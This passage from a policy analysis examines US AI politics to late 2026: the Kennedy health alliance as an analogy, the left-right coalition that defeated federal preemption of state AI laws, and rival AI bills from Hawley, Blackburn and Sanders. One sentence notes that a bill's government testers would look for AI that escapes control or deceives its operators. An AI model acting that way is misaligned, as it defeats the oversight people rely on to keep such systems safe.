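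Merkley and Loewen could not assign distrust at random, so a trait related to distrust may explain part of these results. Canada's parties largely agreed about the pandemic, so party would probably have mattered more in the United States. Merkley's earlier American experiment found that news of an expert consensus backfired among distrustful people, but it measured only stated beliefs. The Canadian study adds evidence on reported behavior.

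These findings are less worrying for AI policy than they look. Health officials needed millions of people to change their habits, whereas a law that makes OpenAI test its models only needs distrustful people not to vote against it. The reversal on masks also had no detectable effect on trust in experts, which is mildly encouraging because AI researchers will probably have to change their advice often too.

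### Make America Healthy Again in office

Opposition to COVID-19 vaccines cemented the alliance between Kennedy's followers and Trump's. Cullinan writes in *The Trump-Kennedy Effect on US Health* (2026) that Kennedy's side believed the new mRNA vaccines were harmful, while libertarian Trump supporters objected to compulsory vaccines and masks. The two groups could oppose the same policy without agreeing on whether the vaccines worked.

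Once in office, Kennedy moved quickly:

- By May 2025, the Food and Drug Administration was recommending COVID-19 vaccines only for the over-65s and for younger people, from the age of 12, who had other health problems, Cullinan reports.
- In June 2025, he dismissed every member of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the outside experts who advise the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. He accused them of conflicts of interest and chose replacements.
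- In September 2025, the new members recommended against a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine for children under four, and postponed a vote on hepatitis B, as Lee (2025) reported in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change*.
- In January 2026, his department stopped recommending six vaccines for every child, including the one for rotavirus, according to Shalev (2026), in *Kennedy Cut Six Vaccines; Six Diseases May Follow Measles*.

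Federal vaccine recommendations matter even to parents who never read them, because they affect which vaccines insurers have to cover. KFF's *Recent Changes in Federal Vaccine Recommendations* (2025) discusses this effect on coverage.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and others sued, arguing that Kennedy had broken the law that governs how federal agencies make decisions. In March 2026 a judge issued a preliminary injunction suspending the changes to the childhood schedule and blocking Kennedy's appointees while the case continues (Techdirt, *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS*, 2026).

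The court's order did not bring back the old committee. By September, the CDC's vaccine decisions had "ground to a halt", according to *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026). In October, a government lawyer told an appeals court that the committee could not meet because the judge might block any new members too (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The appeals judges seemed unsure about the order. One judge could not tell what legal authority it rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. A second federal panel, the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, had not met since 2024 by the time Kennedy began looking for new members (Roll Call, 2026, *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee*).

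Trump and Kennedy have carried on without the experts. In August, Trump signed an order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children and asked parents and doctors to space them out. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* called the order a response to a legal setback. Kennedy then gave the public 30 days to comment on whether to change how the government classifies vaccines (Dunleavy, 2026, *After Trump order, RFK Jr. seeks input on US pediatric vaccine recommendations*). Agencies often ask for public comment, but they normally have working expert committees to help weigh it.

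Cullinan reports that the United States had more than 4,800 measles cases in the first ten months of 2026, 96% of them in unvaccinated people. Vaccination rates had been falling before Kennedy took office, so his policies cannot explain the whole outbreak.

### A split over weedkiller

Pesticides have strained the alliance much more than vaccines have. Many MAHA supporters want the government to restrict glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup. The World Health Organization's cancer agency called it "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, but the US Environmental Protection Agency disagrees, and many farmers depend on glyphosate.

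In late June 2026, a leading farm lobbyist confronted Trump in the Oval Office over an executive order on pesticides, according to an Axios report relayed in Raw Story's *'Shocking' Oval Office clash revealed as Trump's split with MAHA bursts open* (2026). MAHA activists were also unhappy. *Trump tried to appease MAHA’s fury over Roundup. It backfired* (Horn-Muller, 2026) described voters who had backed Trump to clean up the food system as increasingly disenchanted. Raw Story's *MAHA moms threaten to walk as 'frustrated' White House doubles down* (2026) reported that in August they fought publicly with the White House over his decision to expand glyphosate production, and that some of the movement's mothers threatened to leave.

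The conflict extends to plastics. Shortly before the midterm elections, Aronoff (2026) asked in *Are MAHA’s Contradictions Finally Ripping It Apart?* whether Republicans could keep the support of both petrochemical executives and people worried about microplastics.

Kennedy's followers got much of what they wanted on vaccines, where no important part of Trump's coalition opposed them. On pesticides, they faced opposition from farmers and chemical companies. Kennedy also had less control over pesticides, because the Environmental Protection Agency, which is not part of his department, regulates them.

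MAGA populists who want AI rules are in a similar position. The tech right, which has had its own people in the White House, can resist limits on AI development just as the farm lobby resists limits on glyphosate. If the health alliance is a guide, populists are more likely to win rules on children's chatbots than on the training of advanced models. A populist could become health secretary or attorney general and still have no say over AI policy.

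### Freedom from mandates and anger at companies

Refusing a vaccine lets a person defy the government and a drug company at the same time, so people who hate mandates and people who hate drug companies can both oppose a vaccine requirement. Distrust of drug companies is a substantial part of vaccine refusal. *The Politics of Covid Vaccine Hesitancy and Opposition* cites a 2019 Harris poll of 2,000 American adults in which 45% had doubts about vaccine safety. The two most common reasons were online articles and past secrets or wrongdoing by the pharmaceutical industry.

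The two attitudes lead to opposite policies on pesticides. A farmer who wants the government to leave him alone will oppose a ban on glyphosate, while a mother who blames the chemical's manufacturer for illness will demand one.

Most AI safety rules, like pesticide rules, restrict companies, so anger at companies increases support for the rules and hostility to government reduces it. Hardly anyone would see an audit of Anthropic as a violation of their own freedom. This makes the civil-rights argument that rallied opponents of vaccine requirements harder for opponents of AI rules to use. They have to make it on behalf of developers or warn about censorship.

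It would become stronger if a law regulated what people do at home. For instance, a company may need to check everyone's age to keep children away from certain chatbots, and adults could reasonably object to showing identification before using one. A limit on models that people run on their own machines would raise a similar complaint. Campaigners who want to keep libertarians from joining the opposition have good reason to push for duties on large developers rather than on users.

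The freedom argument can also support regulation. Workers may want the right to refuse AI monitoring, and patients may want a human doctor to make decisions about their treatment. "Health freedom" groups already defend a right to refuse something that experts and companies recommend, so some of them might support these rights too.

### The problem of needing expert agencies

Kennedy's followers need scientists to achieve several of their own goals. A government that wants to restrict a pesticide needs toxicologists to show what it does and officials who can defend the decision in court. But the administration has dismissed scientists and cut research budgets, Cullinan writes, and the health department's budget fell by 12.5% this financial year. An alliance that wins power by attacking experts can end up unable to carry out the rest of its programme.

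AI fits this pattern only in part. Populists would have less to dismantle, because the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation is young, while the vaccine committee had advised the government for six decades when Kennedy dismissed its members. They also have less reason to try, since Steve Bannon broadly agrees with Geoffrey Hinton about the danger of advanced AI, whereas Kennedy rejected vaccine experts' conclusions.

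That agreement might end the first time a government tester declares a powerful model safe. Kennedy justified the dismissals by accusing the advisers of being too close to the companies whose products they judged. The same accusation would be easy to make against AI testers, because most people with the right skills have worked for an AI company or taken money from a safety donor. Supporters of Humans First, who have already attacked "Fauci cultists", could readily make it.

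Populists sometimes support expert bodies. Merkley and Loewen point out that populists in the Progressive Era, around the start of the twentieth century, saw impartial experts and a professional civil service as a cure for corrupt party machines. The Food and Drug Administration, which Kennedy now oversees, grew out of reforms of that period. Populists could similarly come to see experts as a check on AI companies, if people believed the experts were independent of those companies.

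How much this matters depends on the rule, since some rules need government experts much more than others:

| Rule | Who has to judge | What happens if the agency loses its experts |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | Judges and juries, with help from expert witnesses | Little changes |
| Published safety plans | Journalists, researchers and rivals, as well as officials | Companies still publish, but false claims are harder to punish |
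| Government approval before release | Government testers | Models wait indefinitely or pass without a proper test |
| A ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe | Whoever decides which AI counts and when scientists agree | A president could appoint scientists who will declare it safe |

Liability is the easiest of these to reconcile with distrust of agencies. American juries have awarded large sums to people who blamed Roundup for their cancer, although the Environmental Protection Agency considers glyphosate unlikely to cause it. A jury can punish a company that a regulator has cleared, which suits populists. It can also get the science wrong, and it acts only after someone has been hurt. Acting afterward may be acceptable when a chatbot harms a child, but a court can do little about a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or kills the plaintiffs.

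Rules against catastrophe therefore need someone to examine a model before its release, and the vaccine committee shows how fragile that arrangement can be. Fixed terms for testers and limits on a minister's power to dismiss them would help, as would published test results that outsiders could check. Humans First has asked for models to get approval before release but leaves the decision to Trump, so the system would depend on one person's judgment. The law should also specify what happens when the testers cannot work. If companies may release a model unless the agency objects, a president who wants no regulation can prevent it by leaving the agency unstaffed.

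## How left and right joined to stop federal limits on state AI laws

Populists and safety groups can help defeat legislation without trusting an expert agency or each other. In 2025 they helped defeat federal preemption of state AI laws twice in Congress, even though Trump's administration wanted it both times and his party controlled both chambers. Trump has since tried to achieve preemption without Congress.

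### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into the "One Big Beautiful Bill", which contained much of Trump's tax and spending programme. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws at risk, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

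Opposition mostly began after the House had passed the bill, by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia and at the time one of Trump's most prominent supporters, had voted for it. Woolf reports that she then announced she had not known about the ban, which she called a violation of states' rights, and would have voted no. Her vote would have defeated the whole bill. The House still had to vote on the Senate's version, so her change of mind threatened the bill.

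Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need to end debate. Under the Byrd rule, senators can remove parts of such a bill that have little to do with the budget. Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, therefore turned the ban into a condition on new federal broadband funding. States that wanted a share would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, let this version stay in the bill.

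In late June, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and a former press secretary to Trump, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders. They supported the rest of the bill and Trump's vision of "American AI dominance", but not a provision that took away states' power to protect their citizens.

Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. It cut the ban to five years and exempted some kinds of state law. Steve Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, and the deal collapsed. Blackburn joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, in proposing an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate passed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws* describes the removed measure as a five-year pause, while StateScoop describes it as the original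 ten-year ban.

### Why four Republicans were enough

The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, counting two independents who sit with the Democrats. If every Democrat voted to remove the ban, the result depended on how many Republicans joined them:

| Republicans voting to remove the ban | Votes to remove it | Votes to keep it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 51 | The ban stays |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | The ban stays, because a tied amendment fails |
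| 4 | 51 | 49 | The ban goes |

The same number of rebels could defeat the whole bill. If three Republicans opposed it, the Senate would split 50–50 and Vice President JD Vance could break the tie, but with a fourth against it the bill would lose 49–51. Later on 1 July, three Republicans voted against the final bill, for reasons unrelated to AI, and it passed 51–50 on Vance's vote.

Woolf names three Republican senators who rebelled against the ban: Josh Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. If they were the only firm opponents, Blackburn was the fourth vote against it, and Cruz's compromise was an attempt to keep her support. But other Republicans may have told their leaders privately that they opposed it too, in which case her vote mattered less than it appears.

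The 99–1 result makes the opposition look much broader than it probably was. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Woolf that late that night everyone "sort of realised that the votes weren't there". After that, a Republican who liked the ban had little reason to vote to keep it, because it was going to lose and a future opponent could use the vote in an advertisement about children or jobs. Even Cruz voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

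The vote shows that at least four Republicans would not support the ban, but not how many of the 52 Republicans who voted to remove it disliked it. Cruz was promoting preemption again within five months, so he probably did not think 99 senators opposed it on principle.

### One vote, many reasons

The people who wanted to stop the ban had very different reasons:

- **State powers.** Greene and the 17 governors thought states should decide for themselves, whatever they decided.
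- **Children.** Angela Paxton, the Texas state senator, wanted to save protections that her legislature had just passed. The Texas legislature meets every two years, so it would have had to wait until 2027 to respond.
- **Work.** Union leaders wanted states to remain free to protect employees.
- **Creative rights.** Tennessee, which has a large music industry, had passed a law against AI imitations of artists' voices, and Blackburn wanted to protect it.
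- **Catastrophic risk.** Safety groups had little prospect of a federal law, and bills in states such as California and New York were their best chance of getting any binding rules for the most advanced models.

Some of these people would have disagreed about almost any AI law. Paxton wants Texas to regulate lightly, while many union leaders want strict rules on automation. A governor who opposes the ban on principle may also veto every AI bill his legislature passes. But Blackburn and Cantwell's amendment only deleted the ban, so nobody had to say what should replace it.

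At about the same time, another alliance between left and right was falling apart. Some MAGA populists and left-wing opponents of monopoly had wanted the government to break up large technology companies. In April 2025, Bannon praised Lina Khan, who had led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Joe Biden, as one of the country's more important political figures. By November, Khan was helping Zohran Mamdani, the left-wing mayor-elect of New York, prepare for office, and Bannon wanted the government to investigate whether Mamdani was in the country legally. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reported that the coalition had collapsed as Trump embraced the AI industry.

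The difference was partly in who had to act. Breaking up a company requires federal officials to bring a case and pursue it for years, and Trump's officials had lost interest. To stop the moratorium, the allies needed only a few senators to refuse consent once.

### A second defeat, in the defence bill

In November 2025, Trump publicly asked Congress to try again, warning that a "patchwork" of state rules would make the country less competitive. He suggested either passing a separate bill or adding the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy. Congress passes this act every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it.

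Cruz and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, showed colleagues language that would override state AI laws. MacKenzie, who works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, pointed out in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* that neither the House nor the Senate had included such language in its version of the defence bill, and that Scalise had published no text. Because the text was secret, opponents could assume the worst. Adams (2025), writing for the conservative Daily Signal, warned that the provision might make many state laws protecting children moot.

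David Sacks led a late push for the proposal from the White House, and large AI developers wanted a federal standard. The US Chamber of Commerce also supported a moratorium, according to S&P Global (2025), and a trade group for technology companies, which would benefit from a ten-year pause, estimated that it would save the federal government $600 billion.

*Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) described an open split among Republicans. Greene repeated her objection about states' rights. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies complained that Trump's main AI adviser represented "Big Tech" and that its interests conflicted with those of Trump's base. On the left, the AI Now Institute's *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI* urged legislators to keep speaking out against preemption.

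On 2 December, Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, but that Republicans would keep looking for another place (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025).

The proposal would have overridden most state AI laws without adding any federal rules, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* gives this as the main reason both attempts failed. This is plausible, because a senator who voted for preemption would have had nothing to offer worried parents in return. But members of Congress still met plenty of opposition when they did offer federal rules in 2026.

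### Trump acts without Congress

On 11 December 2025, nine days after Scalise gave up, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so he used lawsuits and funding conditions. He told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money left over from a federal broadband programme. In July, the Senate had removed a similar condition on broadband funding.

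In the order, Trump also told officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override state rules. He said the bill should spare state laws on child safety, a sensible concession to conservatives like Paxton.

California had the most to lose, because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, as The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) noted. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws or ban states from regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes two further steps:

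- On 20 March 2026, the White House published a framework for legislation, which asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It is a set of recommendations and has no legal force.
- On 1 July, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement. Its theory is that some state AI laws are invalid where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme, even though Congress never said so. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

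Courts would have to accept these arguments before they could invalidate a state law. The threat can still work before a ruling, because a state has to pay lawyers and risk its broadband money in the meantime.

### Offering something in return

In June 2026, supporters of preemption offered a compromise. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, down from the ten originally proposed, and required audits of the leading AI companies twice a year.

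The exchange did not satisfy many opponents of preemption. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

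The White House tried a different trade the same month. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reported that the White House was negotiating to block state AI laws in return for the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age checks online, and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people from unauthorised digital copies of their voice or likeness.

This offer closely matched Blackburn's concerns. She had helped write both named bills, and when she abandoned Cruz's deal she had said states needed to keep their powers until Congress passed laws like the Kids Online Safety Act. A member who had opposed preemption only to protect children or musicians could now get that protection another way. The offer did much less for unions or people worried about catastrophe, and it drew new opposition from free speech groups.

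Neither offer produced a law. In September, Congress still had no consensus on AI and Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

### Where preemption stands in December 2026

No federal statute broadly overrides state AI laws. Trump's order only instructs federal officials, and neither the task force nor the FTC's theory has yet led to a court ruling against a state AI law.

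Obernolte and Trahan have a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could keep their protections for children, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, and laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud.

In November, Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", in which federal law would set a minimum and replace only weaker state laws. States could keep laws that protect people more, as they can with the minimum wage. This would remove much of the reason for opposing preemption, but companies would still face different rules in different states, so the industry would lose much of what it wants from preemption. Someone would also have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

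This year's defence bill could still preempt state AI laws, since congressional leaders had not released its text as of 4 December. The AI measures described in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) concern exports of advanced chips, and one would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months. Scalise circulated last year's preemption proposal without publishing it, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that this year's bill will leave preemption out.

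Democrats won both chambers in November and took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). If Democrats lost none of their own seats, Republicans will have at most 46 senators from January. An ordinary preemption bill would then need at least 14 Democratic votes to reach 60, so Democrats will be able to block one without help from Hawley or any other Republican.

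They will find it much harder to pass their own rules. As Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Trump can veto a bill. Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, so 34 senators could sustain a veto if everyone votes. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but thinks a federal standard is possible.

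### How much populists had to do with it

Blackburn's reversal is the best evidence for populist influence. The governors' letter had not stopped her from making a deal with Cruz, but she abandoned it after Bannon and others complained. Bannon was not the only person lobbying her, however, and the timing does not show whose call mattered. Paul and Johnson are also poor examples of populist pressure, since both have long wanted a smaller federal government and had their own reasons to dislike the ban.

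State officials' defense of their own powers probably explains more of the Republican opposition. The governors were mostly conventional Republicans who praised Trump's AI policy in the same letter. A senator could side with them without attacking technology companies or disagreeing with Trump about anything except who should write the rules. State lawmakers from both parties also stood to lose their own laws and, unlike most voters, knew which laws were at risk.

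Reconciliation made the summer attempt easier because Republicans needed only a simple majority. But it also let any senator force a vote on an amendment, so party leaders could not protect the ban by preventing a vote to remove it. The Byrd rule forced Cruz to rewrite the ban but did not defeat it.

The defence bill, by contrast, needed 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. The 47 Democrats could have blocked it on their own if they had been willing to hold up a bill that the armed forces depend on. The December defeat may therefore not have needed Republican rebels, as the summer one did. Even so, the split among Republicans probably made it easier for Scalise to drop the proposal, since keeping it would have meant asking his own members to defend something many of them disliked.

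Organised lobbying is the least convincing explanation on its own, because some of the best-funded lobbyists in Washington were on the losing side. Campaigners against preemption helped by telling legislators and reporters what was in the bills, but some of the account of how the alliance won also comes from them. MacKenzie and Beall, who both spoke to Woolf, work for groups that benefit if people believe that left and right can beat the technology industry. Beall said it was the first time in recent memory he had seen the industry "suffer a defeat like that".

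Populists had much less influence over Trump than over Congress. Douglas Farrar, a former FTC official under Biden, told Axios in November 2025 that populists seemed to have lost their ability to influence Trump's policy agenda. The executive order a month later fits that view. A handful of senators can stop a bill, but the order needed only Trump's signature, so his coalition had no vote on it.

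### Pressure on the states

States have kept passing AI laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were increasingly regulating AI even though Trump had told them not to. But the victories in Congress have not protected every state law.

Colorado passed one of the country's broadest AI laws in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people about AI. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably added to the pressure to change the law, but Polis, a Democrat, had had doubts about the original since he signed it, and businesses had been asking for changes long before Trump's order.

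The White House has also pressured Republican-led states directly. In February 2026 it told Republican leaders in Utah that it opposed a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google. The bill would have made large AI developers publish plans for preventing catastrophes and protecting children. The legislature ended its session in March without passing it. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis, also a Republican, wanted new protections against AI and had support in the state Senate. The state House, whose speaker preferred to leave the subject to the federal government, did not pass them in that spring's regular session.

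These bills show that the advantage of blocking legislation can shift from one side to the other. In the US Senate, four Republican rebels could win because 47 Democrats were ready to vote with them. Utah has far fewer Democratic legislators, so Fiefia needed votes from most of his own party. He also needed them to agree on a text and pass it through both chambers before the session ended, while the White House only had to persuade enough of them to wait.

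## Whether the same allies can agree on a law

To defeat preemption, senators only had to agree to reject one proposal. Many of its opponents also want federal rules on AI, but they have written several incompatible versions. Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The table compares four plans by politicians who have opposed the industry, together with a letter that the conservative group Humans First organised.

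| Proposal | Trigger | Who would enforce it | Backers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Department of Energy | Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Foreseeable harm from an AI product | Mainly courts, through lawsuits | Senator Marsha Blackburn (Republican) | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
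| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Building or upgrading an AI data centre | Department of Energy; Commerce Department for exports | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Went to the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developing superintelligence, or any advanced AI during a pause | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Unveiled in September 2026; not law |
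| Letter to Trump | Releasing a potentially dangerous frontier model | The federal government | Steve Bannon, Amy Kremer and more than 60 other Trump allies | Sent in May 2026; no legal force |

### What each proposal would do

Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would make developers of the largest models take part in government testing. A company would have to hand over its code, training data and model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) if the Secretary of Energy requested them. A company that refused could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a company that took part could release its model even if the model did badly in the tests.

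The testers would look for AI that escapes control or deceives its operators, and for damage to "healthy labor markets", a worry that unions and safety groups approach very differently. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including options for licensing. The Secretary could change the definition of a covered model only if Congress passed a resolution approving the change. That limit might reassure people who distrust agencies, but it would make the rule slow to adapt if companies learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

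Blackburn's draft covers much more and runs to nearly 300 pages. She worked on it with the White House, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). AI developers would owe users a "duty of care", meaning they would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft also contains the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, and would end Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. It would override some state AI laws but let states go further in protecting people, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

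A package like this can attract allies who want different things. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, includes an endorsement from the AI Policy Network, where Mark Beall works. Beall had called the 2025 vote a defeat for the industry, so at least one group on the winning side will accept some preemption in return for federal rules. A package also attracts opponents, since ending Section 230 would give every large website a reason to fight a bill about AI.

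Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would stop construction first and bargain afterwards. Under their *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), nobody could build or upgrade a large AI data centre until Congress had passed laws that met a long list of conditions:

- The government reviews AI products and approves them before release.
- Workers share in the gains from AI, and new policies prevent job losses.
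- New data centres create union jobs, take no subsidies and do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment.
- Nearby communities can reject a data centre.

The bill's findings list Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity alongside the net worth of Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* criticizes the bill for never defining "safe" or "effective", which makes it hard to know what would satisfy its sponsors.

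The moratorium makes more sense as a bargaining device than as a safety rule. Companies can now keep building if Congress fails to agree on a law, but under the moratorium that failure would mean no new data centres, so the industry would need a law. However, companies could still train models in their existing data centres, and the sponsors would still need a majority to enact the moratorium. One forecaster gave the bill a "less than zero" chance, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

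The superintelligence ban is the most drastic of the five. Sanders and Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules, and ban superintelligence permanently. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. An advisory board of AI experts would help the agency, so this populist bill depends on experts more than most. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that some current employees of AI companies support the bill.

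Much depends on how a law defines superintelligence. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's definition, a system must pursue broad goals by itself for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and be potentially able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. Sanders and Casar's summary requires only that a system match human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks." A court could plausibly decide that some models already on sale meet that test. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI now in use already has traits the bill would ban. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

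The Trump allies' letter, which calls for approval before release, is much shorter. It compares advanced AI to nuclear systems and aviation, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*. The signers blame "unelected elites" for experimenting on the public. At the time, even officials who favoured testing had backed away from giving the government the power to approve models. By early June, Trump had signed an order setting up a process to review the national security risks of advanced AI before release, Fortune (2026) reported. That is at best a partial success for the signers, since a review amounts to approval only if someone has the power to block a release.

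### Where the remedies conflict

All these people want AI companies to answer to someone, but they disagree about whom. SAN's *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* contrasts Casar, who wants Congress to limit concentrated power by law and fund regulators to enforce the limits, with Bannon, who wants the president to use presidential power against the industry. Sanders also works mostly through Congress, though he has asked Trump to negotiate a joint pause on advanced AI with China. A law would bind Trump and his successors. Sanders's supporters think the industry has captured Trump, so an approval system that he ran would do little to reassure them.

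Sanders and Bannon's disagreement over China also affects the timing. Curi reported from their September rally that Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home. Bannon could still support one clause of the moratorium bill, which would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable safety and labour laws. Those countries could well include China. But Sanders would lift the ban once China passed such laws, and Bannon presumably would not.

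Allies on the left disagree with each other too. Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labour, told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of extinction was "alienating among certain people on the labor left". He also doubted that the head of the AFL-CIO could say clearly what AI policy the federation wanted. Unions have had more success winning limits on AI through contracts, as Hollywood writers and actors did in 2023.

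People who want strict AI regulation can still oppose a particular bill. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who urged the Senate to create an AI agency in 2023, accepts that the country may need a pause lasting years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he opposes the bill because he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found likely Democratic presidential candidates unwilling to take a side on the pause.

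### How a majority can block everything and pass nothing

In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, a bill needs 51 votes to pass. The industry has 47 allies. Of the other 53 members, 20 care most about workers, 18 about children and 15 about catastrophe. Each of these three groups prefers its own bill to no bill, and no bill to a rival group's bill. The industry's allies prefer no bill to any of the three.

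| Proposal (all numbers invented) | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry's allies: cancel all state AI laws | 47 | 53 | Fails |
| Workers' group: limits on automation | 20 | 80 | Fails |
| Children's group: a ban on chatbots for minors | 18 | 82 | Fails |
| Catastrophe group: compulsory tests before release | 15 | 85 | Fails |

The three groups can defeat the industry's proposal and then, with the same seats, fail to pass a bill of their own. If each group preferred the others' bills to no bill, any of the three bills would pass by 53 to 47. They could also combine their bills, but only if every group preferred the whole package to no bill. Even the smallest group could block it, because the other two have only 38 votes.

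The industry's allies have an easier task, since they need only four more votes. They could offer the children's group its chatbot ban in exchange for its votes to cancel all other state AI laws, and win 65 to 35. The White House tried something similar in June 2026 when it offered online safety rules for children in return for preemption.

Real politicians are less rigid than these groups. When someone asked Hawley about the data centre moratorium, he answered, "What they're getting at there is the real concern people have". He did not promise to vote for it, but a senator who hated the idea would have said so. Hawley has also written a bill with Mark Warner, a moderate Democrat, to track jobs lost to AI. People with different fears can often support a rule that only collects information, because they don't yet have to agree on what to do with it.

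### The votes in Congress from January 2027

When Democrats take control of both chambers in January, they will have at least 54 Senate seats to the Republicans' 46, if they lost none of their own in November. In the House, a majority is at least 218 of the 435 seats. With every seat filled and everyone voting, the thresholds are:

- **To end debate in the Senate:** 60 votes, so 54 Democrats would need six Republicans.
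- **To override a veto in the Senate:** 67 votes, so they would need 13 Republicans.
- **To override a veto in the House:** 290 votes, so a bare majority of 218 Democrats would need 72 Republicans.

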